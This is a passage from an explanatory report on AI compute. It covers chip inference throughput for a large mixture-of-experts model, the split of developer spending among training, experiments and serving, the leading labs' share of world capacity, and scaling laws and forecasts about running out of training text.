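In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce. The estimate covers the 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity in FLOP/s. It assumes that all of them run Kimi K2.6, an open mixture-of-experts model with a trillion total parameters and 32 billion active, and that each user receives at least 35 tokens per second.

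A request goes through two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and store intermediate results for each token in a memory area called the KV cache. In decoding, they write the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the parameters and through everything in the cache. Epoch AI's simplifying assumption is that the time for a stage is the larger of two times, one for the arithmetic and one for moving data:

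$$t = \max(t_{\text{arithmetic}},\ t_{\text{data}})$$

The chips can do both at once, so the faster one adds little to the total.

If a GB200 rack serves *B* users together, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, prefill needs about *B* milliseconds of arithmetic and 0.9 + 0.0005*B* milliseconds of data movement, so arithmetic determines how long it takes. Decoding is limited by data movement instead. At 4 bits each, the parameters fill 500 gigabytes, and fetching them takes 0.868 milliseconds per token, or 868 milliseconds for the answer. Fetching the users' caches adds 0.5*B* milliseconds, while the arithmetic for the answer takes only about 0.5*B* milliseconds.

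Operators can overlap the stages by using arithmetic circuits that would be idle during decoding to start on the next batch's prompts, a technique called chunked prefill. The time for a whole batch is then

$$t = \max(1.5B,\ 869 + 0.5B) \text{ milliseconds}$$

and the rack's output is 1,000*B* tokens divided by that time. For four batch sizes the formula gives:

| Users in the batch | Arithmetic (ms) | Data movement (ms) | Output tokens per second |
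|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 919 | 109,000 |
| 400 | 600 | 1,069 | 374,000 |
| 869 | 1,304 | 1,304 | 667,000 |
| 1,600 | 2,400 | 1,669 | 667,000 |

Up to 869 users, adding users to a batch makes better use of the parameters that the chips have to fetch anyway. Beyond that point, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and a bigger batch only slows everyone's answers. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the crossover comes at 130 users.

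Epoch AI also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in one pass. This can triple decoding speed when memory bandwidth is the limit. It doesn't speed up prefill, so total output increases about 1.6- to 2-fold.

### Calibration and the world total

These calculations assume perfect hardware. To correct them, Epoch AI fitted three quantities to 111 runs of Kimi K2.5 from InferenceX, a public collection of speed tests by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. K2.5 appears to have the same core architecture as K2.6. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The 30% figure also accounts for the time chips spend sending data to one another, which Epoch AI's model does not include separately.

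The uncorrected model overestimated speeds in the tests fivefold on average, though the error was smaller for systems with high output. For a GB200 rack with 8,000-token prompts, the correction lowered the estimate from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. The corrected estimate is an extrapolation, because the largest tests used much smaller systems than a full rack.

Multiplying by the number of racks gives the total for all the GB200 and GB300 chips. Only the first two columns come from Epoch AI. The last column is the output multiplied by the number of prompt tokens per answer token.

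| Prompt and answer length (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Prompt tokens read per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 160 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 150 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 64 billion |

Output falls 40-fold between the first row and the last, with the same chips and the same model. Most of the fall comes from processing 16 times as much prompt text for each answer. The other factor of 2.5 arises because each token takes more chip time to process in a longer text. Someone who knew the world's FLOP/s exactly, but not the length of a typical request, could still be wrong about its token output by a factor of 40.

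The 500 million figure is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI modelled every request as new, but an agent sends many requests in a row, each repeating most of the earlier conversation. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* explains that an operator can avoid reprocessing the repeated text by keeping the KV cache between requests. If 80% of a 128,000-token prompt were already cached, the chips would process only 25,600 new tokens, although each of those would still have to attend to the full context.

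Keeping those caches takes a lot of memory. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran 512 coding sessions for eight hours on a server with eight B300 chips. When the server could use only the chips' own memory, 60% of its prefill work was recomputing text it had already processed. Adding shared storage for the caches raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold without changing the server's FLOP/s. The share of successful requests that received a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. WEKA sells data storage, so it has an interest in this result, but the result fits with how the cache works.

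The loss from long prompts also depends on the model. In September 2026, Epoch AI measured how long four leading models took to begin an answer. The delay grew with the square of the prompt's length for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to the length for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. If the world ran on models like the two Claude models, the loss might be much less than a factor of 40.

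A system's usable capacity also depends on how quickly its users need answers. In MLPerf tests reported by Nexithon Technologies, Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform produced 48,929 tokens per second when it served 1,536 requests at once. Each user received about 32 tokens per second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests at once, each user received 161 tokens per second, but the total was only 804. The first total is about 61 times the second.

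### Agent capacity has grown faster than computing capacity

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which rates chips by how much work they can do for AI agents (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. It holds the workload fixed and uses the GB300 as its unit. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index rates one GB300 as equal to about 25 H100s for agent work, ten times the ratio of their 8-bit FLOP/s.

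Memory capacity is one likely reason the gap is so large. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500, which leaves 140 for users' caches, or 17.5 per chip. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes, which leaves about 280 gigabytes per chip after loading the same model. Based on Epoch AI's figures, a 128,000-token prompt needs about 4.5 gigabytes of cache, so an H100 has room for about four such prompts and a GB300 for about 62. With more prompts in memory, the chips can process larger batches and use each parameter they fetch for more prompts.

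In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li then combined the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data. This gave the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity mentioned earlier, compared with 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity measured in 8-bit FLOP/s. In effect, the method weights each chip sold by its index score instead of its FLOP/s, so the total rises faster when buyers switch to chips that are especially good at this work.

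A hypothetical fleet that starts the year with 80 H100s and 20 GB300s, then adds 83 GB300s, can reproduce both numbers. Measured in H100 equivalents, its capacity rises from 80 + 20 × 2.5 = 130 to 337.5 for FLOP/s, or 2.6-fold, and from 80 + 20 × 25 = 580 to 2,655 for agent work, or 4.6-fold. If the owner then bought only GB300s until there were 300 of them, FLOP/s would grow 2.5-fold the next year and agent capacity 2.9-fold. The two growth rates would nearly match because H100s would no longer make up much of the fleet.

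That makes the 4.6-fold rate risky to extrapolate. It reflects a year in which a much better generation of chips replaced an older one, and it will persist only if later generations bring similar jumps, as the next one may. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that, compared with the previous generation, it has up to twice the performance in training tests but more than ten times the agent throughput per watt. Koparkar works for Nvidia, and the two results may not be in the same units, so their ratio is only a rough guide.

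Epoch AI's May analysis estimated that inference capacity was growing more slowly, at 3.4-fold a year. It used world totals for FLOP/s, which were growing 3.4-fold a year, and memory bandwidth, which was growing 4.1-fold, and it held the model and request length constant. The later index includes communication between chips and focuses on agents, so the two rates measure different things. Both leave out improvements in the models. The index is also calculated rather than measured, and the gap between an H100 and a GB300 would be narrower for a workload with a small model and short prompts.

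### One measure or several

Tracking several hardware measures is useful because different workloads have different bottlenecks. Pretraining depends mainly on FLOP/s and the links between chips, while decoding depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Long agent sessions also need memory capacity. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) makes this point about agents, whose need for memory relative to arithmetic varies widely with the task and the model. If bandwidth kept growing 4.1-fold a year and FLOP/s 3.4-fold, there would be 75% more bandwidth per FLOP/s after three years, and the bottleneck for some workloads would move from memory to arithmetic, which a forecaster could not predict from either trend alone.

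Chip designs are also becoming less alike. Groq, for example, makes processors that hold data in memory on the chip itself instead of in the separate high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia's chips use. A world total for high-bandwidth memory would omit Groq's processors, and their FLOP/s are a poor guide to how quickly they generate text. US export rules already set separate limits on a chip's processing performance and its memory bandwidth.

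Using several measures is harder than using one. A single figure for FLOP/s can go into a multiplication like the worked run above, and it can be linked to the long record in Epoch AI's database of AI models, which goes back to 1950. Forecasting from four separate trends in FLOP/s, bandwidth, memory and links requires deciding how much each one matters. That depends on an assumption about the workload, and workloads change. Until August 2026, SemiAnalysis' standard tests used single requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. SemiAnalysis then added a test based on real coding agents. It has spent more than $3 million on the whole dataset.

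A composite such as Epoch AI's index produces a single number by fixing the workload in advance. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, instead replays recorded agent sessions on a real system and counts how many agents it can support per megawatt at an acceptable speed. This avoids most of the assumptions about efficiency and skips the conversion from watts to chips. But it requires a working system, so it can't be used to rate chips that a company plans to install in 2028. The result can also change when software improves. For example, in tests cited by Nexithon Technologies, the request-scheduling program TaiChi completed up to 40% more requests on time than the best alternatives.

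For pretraining, peak FLOP/s still works well enough as a measure, because utilisation changes slowly and plausible values for it differ by less than a factor of two. For agents, peak FLOP/s left out more than half of one year's growth in capacity. Forecasting how many agents the world can run requires at least memory bandwidth, memory capacity and a typical request length.

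## How computation is divided among training, experiments and users

Developers spend most of their computation on experiments and on serving users, and the shares change from year to year, so a company's total usable FLOP is not enough to work out how many went into its best model. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs every month. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model of 2023. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's average of about 900,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 could have performed 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP over the year, enough for more than 20 runs the size of Grok 4's.

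### What companies spend on each use

R&D compute includes the final training run that produces a released model, along with work such as trial runs, generating synthetic training text and training unreleased models. The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Investor documents seen by journalists listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, which OpenAI was writing off over several years. Epoch AI assumed that the write-off was spread over two years, so it counted the full research compute as $2 billion and total R&D compute as $5 billion.

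In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs of OpenAI's released models used 9.6% of that R&D compute, or about $480 million. This was 7% of everything OpenAI spent on compute that year. Most of the $480 million went to GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million, and the three high values give $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure for GPT-4.5 would leave three-quarters of the R&D compute for other work.

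Figures for other companies come from press reports and, for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, from the documents they published when they went public in January 2026. Quartz (2026) reported what OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, in 2025.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | 9.6% |
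| OpenAI, 2025, Microsoft's bill only | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 36% | unknown |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | unknown |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | 12.3% |

The last column covers a full twelve months for MiniMax and Z.ai. The Microsoft row counts all R&D payments as R&D compute and all "cost of revenue" payments as inference, which may not be exact. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes OpenAI's 2025 split as roughly even. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative because they are based on second-hand reports of the company's accounts.

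Denain and Wu expected companies trailing the frontier to devote more of their R&D compute to final runs, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's data fit this expectation, but Z.ai's don't. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's R&D compute that went to final runs drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Three companies are too few to tell whether the expectation is correct.

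These are also shares of money rather than of FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between jobs. If final runs get 10% of the R&D money and reach 40% utilisation, while everything else reaches 20%, final runs account for 18% of the FLOP.

For 2026, there are good totals for spending on compute, but no breakdown among training, experiments and users. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter and took in $11.6 billion in revenue, according to the share prospectus described in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion. Sacra, a research firm, reports that the ratio of revenue to compute and infrastructure expense fell from 2.08 to 1.72 between the two quarters, and that Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of expensive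 short-term compute. Part of the rise in spending therefore reflects higher prices rather than more chips. The ratio also doesn't show how much computation went to customers, because the expense includes research.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Each new numbered GPT model used to take about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5 came out that August. It very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

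Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to post-training, which is all training after pretraining. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then they found ways to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model that once took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would take $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The factor of ten is rough because it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

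OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company had neither the time nor the compute. Reinforcement learning requires many trial runs, which take more compute on a larger model, and developers have to build the training tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI took a smaller model and scaled its post-training as far as it could.

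GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included. When it came out, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and the bill from Microsoft alone later exceeded that projection. It is also unclear what to count as GPT-5's training compute. If a larger model wrote some of its training text, one could argue for counting part of the compute used to train that model as well.

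Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training could not keep improving models with so little additional compute. If a developer starts with 1 unit of post-training compute for every 100 of pretraining, tripling the post-training raises the total by only 2%. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate it would equal pretraining compute after eight months, and tripling it at that point would double the total. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. Epoch AI acknowledged that a shortage of good text or of reinforcement-learning tasks might limit the next run.

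GPT-6 is out, but there seems to be no public estimate of its training compute, so nobody outside OpenAI can check the forecast. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since February 2026, which could be due to a much larger training run, better data or better methods.

### The trend in training compute

The training compute of the largest language models has grown four- to fivefold a year, but the best models have not always followed that trend. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold yearly growth would have multiplied compute by 56 over that period. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller competitors, so the size of the largest training run was an unreliable measure of capability.

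Growth in training compute has been hard to check since early 2025, because Epoch AI has only limited data on closed models after that point. The largest training run it knows of is still Grok 4's, from July 2025. If growth had continued at four- to fivefold a year, someone should by now have trained a model with seven to ten times as much compute as Grok 4. Either growth has slowed or runs of that size have happened without outsiders knowing.

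Counts of large models have the same weakness. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027. The projection covers only publicly announced models whose compute someone can estimate, so a count well below 30 in January 2027 could mean either fewer large runs or less disclosure.

### How much of the world's capacity the leading developers use

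In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI computing capacity. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about installation delays, because of which estimates of the world total run from 12 to 16 million.

In September, Epoch AI published estimates for five developers. The last column here divides them by 16 million.

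| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

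Together, the five had 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million or 51% of 12 million. Google DeepMind's interval is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, but about half of that goes to its cloud business and some of the rest to products such as recommendation systems. Meta also uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Smaller developers, open models and work on images, biology and robotics probably account for much of the remaining capacity.

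### The headroom argument

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. If the leading developers keep growing faster than the industry, their share of it must rise:

$$\text{share after } t \text{ years} = \text{share today} \times \left(\frac{\text{developers' yearly growth}}{\text{world's yearly growth}}\right)^t$$

Epoch AI worked through a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% and grow fourfold a year in a world growing threefold. They would have about 80% within five years. The share cannot pass 100%, so before then their growth must slow to the world's rate or the world's growth must speed up to match theirs. The outcome is very sensitive to the two growth rates:

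| Developers' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years to go from 20% to 40% | Years to go from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 3.4× | 3× | 5.5 | 13 |
| 3× | 3× | never | never |

If new capacity kept growing at its recent pace, the world's total capacity would eventually grow 2.5× a year. The 3.4× comes from OpenAI's plans to reach 12 GW by the end of 2027, which would require its power to grow 2.5-fold a year. Chips that get about a third more efficient each year would turn that into 3.4-fold growth in computing capacity. On those plans alone, the limit would be more than a decade away. Anthropic has been growing faster than OpenAI, with compute spending rising fourfold a year compared with OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

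The limit would also recede if chipmakers and builders sped up. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year, so quadrupling new capacity each year would require roughly tripling spending. Spending would have to rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $9 trillion in 2029, which is hard to imagine unless AI has already made the world economy much larger. Borrowing can help for a while. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion that investors lent for data centres and chips for Anthropic, under a programme announced when the company had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, although Broadcom and Google had to guarantee much of the debt.

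In practice, the shortage could come well before 100%, because other companies have long contracts for much of the existing capacity. A developer can buy out those contracts. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

None of this directly limits the size of the best model. A final training run that uses 5% of a company's computation could grow fourfold a year while the company's total grows threefold, and it would take eight years to reach half of that total. The company would have to shift computation away from experiments or customers. Epoch AI expects growth in the leading developers' computation to slow unless the world economy changes fundamentally, which would push back any forecast date that depends on that growth. It does not expect growth to stop, because chips would keep improving and even flat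 spending would add to the stock.

### Users and researchers compete for the same chips

A chip that is serving customers can't be used for research at the same time. R&D's share of OpenAI's compute spending fell from 74% in 2024 to about half in 2025. If a company's total capacity quadruples in a year while R&D's share falls from 74% to 50%, its R&D capacity grows 2.7-fold. A forecaster who assumed that R&D capacity had also quadrupled would overestimate it by almost half.

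Demand for tokens seems to be rising faster than supply. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens Google processes, and one estimate of the total for all providers, had each grown about tenfold in a year, while the world's capacity to produce tokens from a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI also estimated what demand would be if all software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. With 30 million engineers, 47% of them daily users, and 1 to 25 million output tokens per user per day, demand would be roughly 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. Nvidia's newest chips could easily meet that demand for chat, but might fall far short for agents, because very long requests cut the chips' output to 500 million tokens per second.

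Prices and rationing also suggest that demand for compute exceeds supply. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) argues that the biggest cloud companies would not meet demand even with the nearly $700 billion they planned to invest that year, partly because some of that money pays for future leases and power contracts.

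Users compete with research for computation, but their payments also help to rent next year's research chips. Anthropic earned about two dollars for each dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026. Researchers are also becoming heavy users of inference. Epoch AI estimates that the value of the coding-agent work used by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month, and that computation could reasonably count as either research or inference.

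Token counts are a weak measure of this demand. Google's 1.2 billion tokens per second very likely include users' prompts as well as the answers. If prompts are eight times as long as answers, only about 130 million of those tokens are output, and each output token takes much more computation than an input token. A token from a small search model also takes far less computation than one from a leading model, and totals rarely separate the two. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* cites Vercel, a web-software company whose July data showed a 59% rise in token volume but only a 37% rise in spending, so the average token had become about 14% cheaper.

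The tenfold growth also doesn't measure demand alone, because companies count only the tokens they serve, which leaves out requests refused under a quota. If capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold while tokens served grew tenfold, the remaining factor of three must have come from smaller or more efficient models, easier requests or the use of chips that had been idle.

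## What the amount of training data does and does not show

Pretraining needs text as well as computation, and the supply of text is growing much more slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3% a year, while the compute that developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. Progress has continued so far, despite several forecasts that the slow growth of text would soon stall it, because developers get more out of the same text than forecasters expected and because models now learn a great deal from tasks. For the same reasons, the number of training tokens is a poor guide to capability.

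### The best ratio of tokens to parameters

In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, more parameters and more text both lower the loss, but a developer with a fixed amount of training compute who doubles the parameters has to halve the tokens. The formula gives these losses for models that all use Chinchilla's training compute, 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
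|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 1.25 | 0.052 | 0.241 | 1.983 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 35 billion | 2.8 trillion | 80 | 0.106 | 0.134 | 1.930 |
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 320 | 0.134 | 0.111 | 1.934 |
| 8.75 billion | 11.2 trillion | 1,280 | 0.169 | 0.091 | 1.950 |

The total includes the 1.69 that no model can remove. Minimising the formula at fixed compute gives the best size and the best amount of text:

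$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

With the fitted constants, the best use of ten times the compute is to train a model with 2.8 times the parameters on 3.5 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best split in two other ways, and both gave a factor of about 3.2 for parameters and tokens alike.

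This contradicted earlier advice. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text, and most of the large models that followed were trained on about 300 billion tokens. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the earlier experiments used the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how much each training step adjusts the parameters, for runs of every length. This made short runs perform worse than they could have and skewed the advice towards large models.

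The test was Chinchilla, which used about the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. It did better on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, it scored 67.5%, over 7 points more than Gopher. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb. According to the formula, the best model would be half Chinchilla's size, but the table shows that the loss barely changes between 20 and 320 tokens per parameter.

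### Why developers use more text than the rule recommends

Van Duijn and colleagues stress that the rule minimizes loss for a given training budget and does not count the compute needed to run the model afterwards. In the table, the 8.75-billion-parameter model has a loss only 0.014 above Chinchilla's and takes an eighth as much compute to run. If users then generate 10 trillion tokens, training and running Chinchilla takes a total of 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 7.6 × 10^23 for the smaller model.

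The computation saved by training a smaller model on more data depends on how heavily people use the model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) compares a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 276 billion tokens with a 5.4-billion-parameter model trained on 367 billion tokens, which reaches the same loss. With 200 billion tokens of use, the smaller model saves 2.6% of the total computation.

Overtraining means training a model on more text than the rule recommends. A model overtrained fivefold is trained on 100 tokens per parameter. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 about tenfold and the 8-billion-parameter version nearly a hundredfold. Patel and Han report that frontier models are overtrained up to a hundredfold, partly because reinforcement learning requires them to generate so much text.

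At fixed compute, overtraining a model by a factor of 100 in tokens per parameter means using ten times as many tokens and a tenth of the parameters. Someone who knows a training run's exact FLOP could therefore still misestimate its token count by a factor of ten.

### How much public text there is

Researchers at Epoch AI have twice estimated when developers will run out of public text written by people. The first paper, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), projected that high-quality text would run out in 2024, with 90% intervals that ended before 2026. Its two projections for low-quality text were 2032 and 2040. But Epoch AI staff, when polled, gave only a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

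The second estimate, in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The estimated effective stock was 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The estimate starts from Google's index, which Villalobos and colleagues put at about 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, their median estimate was 510 trillion. They then judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without harming the model, and that training on the text repeatedly could be equivalent to having up to five times as much. For example, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and tripling that to account for repetition gives the equivalent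 of 306 trillion.

The largest datasets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would hold about 330 trillion by 2028. Because demand grows so fast, even a large error in the estimated stock changes the exhaustion date only a little. Raising the estimate from 100 trillion tokens to 1,000 trillion delays exhaustion by 2.6 years. The date is more sensitive to the growth rate. Another Epoch AI estimate has language datasets growing 3.7-fold a year, which would take them from 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion in 2.6 years instead of 3.9.

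Two findings account for most of the change in the estimate between 2022 and 2024. The first estimate counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, half from the web and half from collections such as books and scientific papers. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could train better models than the curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Others found that models can train on the same text several times with little harm, which raised the estimate another two- to fivefold.

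### The forecasts compared with late 2026

The 2022 date was wrong. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than the first estimate's entire stock of high-quality data, and larger training runs followed.

It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast that the text will run out when a training run reaches about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The largest known run, Grok 4's, used about a hundredth of that. If xAI had spent all of Grok 4's compute on pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, the run would have used about 41 trillion tokens. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundredfold overtraining, it would have used 410 trillion, more than the effective stock. xAI probably did neither, but outsiders can't tell where in that range the real number lies. Developers publish very little about their data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, for two open models, gives the size of the training set only as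 trillions of tokens.

The lecture slides *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026) compare two well-known opinions. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that pretraining would end because "we have but one internet". In November 2025 Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, reported a very large improvement and "No walls in sight!" The acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's loss record supports Vinyals so far, and the loss Kaplan published for Anthropic is also still falling. However, OpenAI's record covers only code, which is one of the easier kinds of text to generate and to check automatically, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary prose.

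Running out of new text would not stop pretraining at once. A developer can keep enlarging the model on the same text, and Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the gains from this could match those from up to 100 times more compute before levelling off. Training compute has recently grown four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate a 100-fold increase takes about three years.

### Repeating the same text

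An epoch is one pass through the training text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure how much additional epochs improve a model. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

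They replaced the number of tokens in the scaling law with an effective number, *D′*:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* the number of repetitions after the first epoch, and *R\** a constant that they estimated at about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Epochs | Equivalent in new text (multiple of the unique text) | Average value of a token compared with a new one |
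|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 66% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 37% |
| unlimited | 16 | approaches 0 |

The last row is an overestimate, because the formula can't represent repetition making a model worse. Some of the models tested did get worse when they were trained on the same text dozens of times. They overfitted, meaning that they memorised the training text and became worse at predicting other text.

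Kim and colleagues studied training with just 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With standard settings, more passes over the data eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this by increasing weight decay, with the best value about 30 times the usual one. Weight decay continually pulls the parameters towards zero, which makes memorising harder. With this change, larger models always did better, and the loss approached 3.43 as the model grew.

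Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better still. With enough 300-million-parameter models, the loss approached 3.34, or 3.27 after further tuning. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result of combining all the methods. Such a group of models takes a lot of compute to run, but Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate a group of eight and kept 83% of the improvement. They also trained an existing model further on mathematics, and got better results from 4 billion tokens with their methods than from 73 billion with the usual ones.

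These are small experiments. Llama 3's training set was 75,000 times as large as 200 million tokens, and the claim that the gains persist at larger scales is an extrapolation.

Researchers disagree about how to use spare compute when training data is limited. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended increasing epochs somewhat faster than parameters. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the scaling law and fits it to hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters. It finds that beyond a threshold that depends on the amount of data, more repetition does harm and compute is better used on a larger model. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) studies sparse training instead, on the reasoning that updating every parameter at every step may use up a small dataset sooner. The best number of epochs probably depends on the rest of the training setup,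 so no fixed multiplier can convert the amount of unique text into the amount of useful text.

### Filtering and synthetic text

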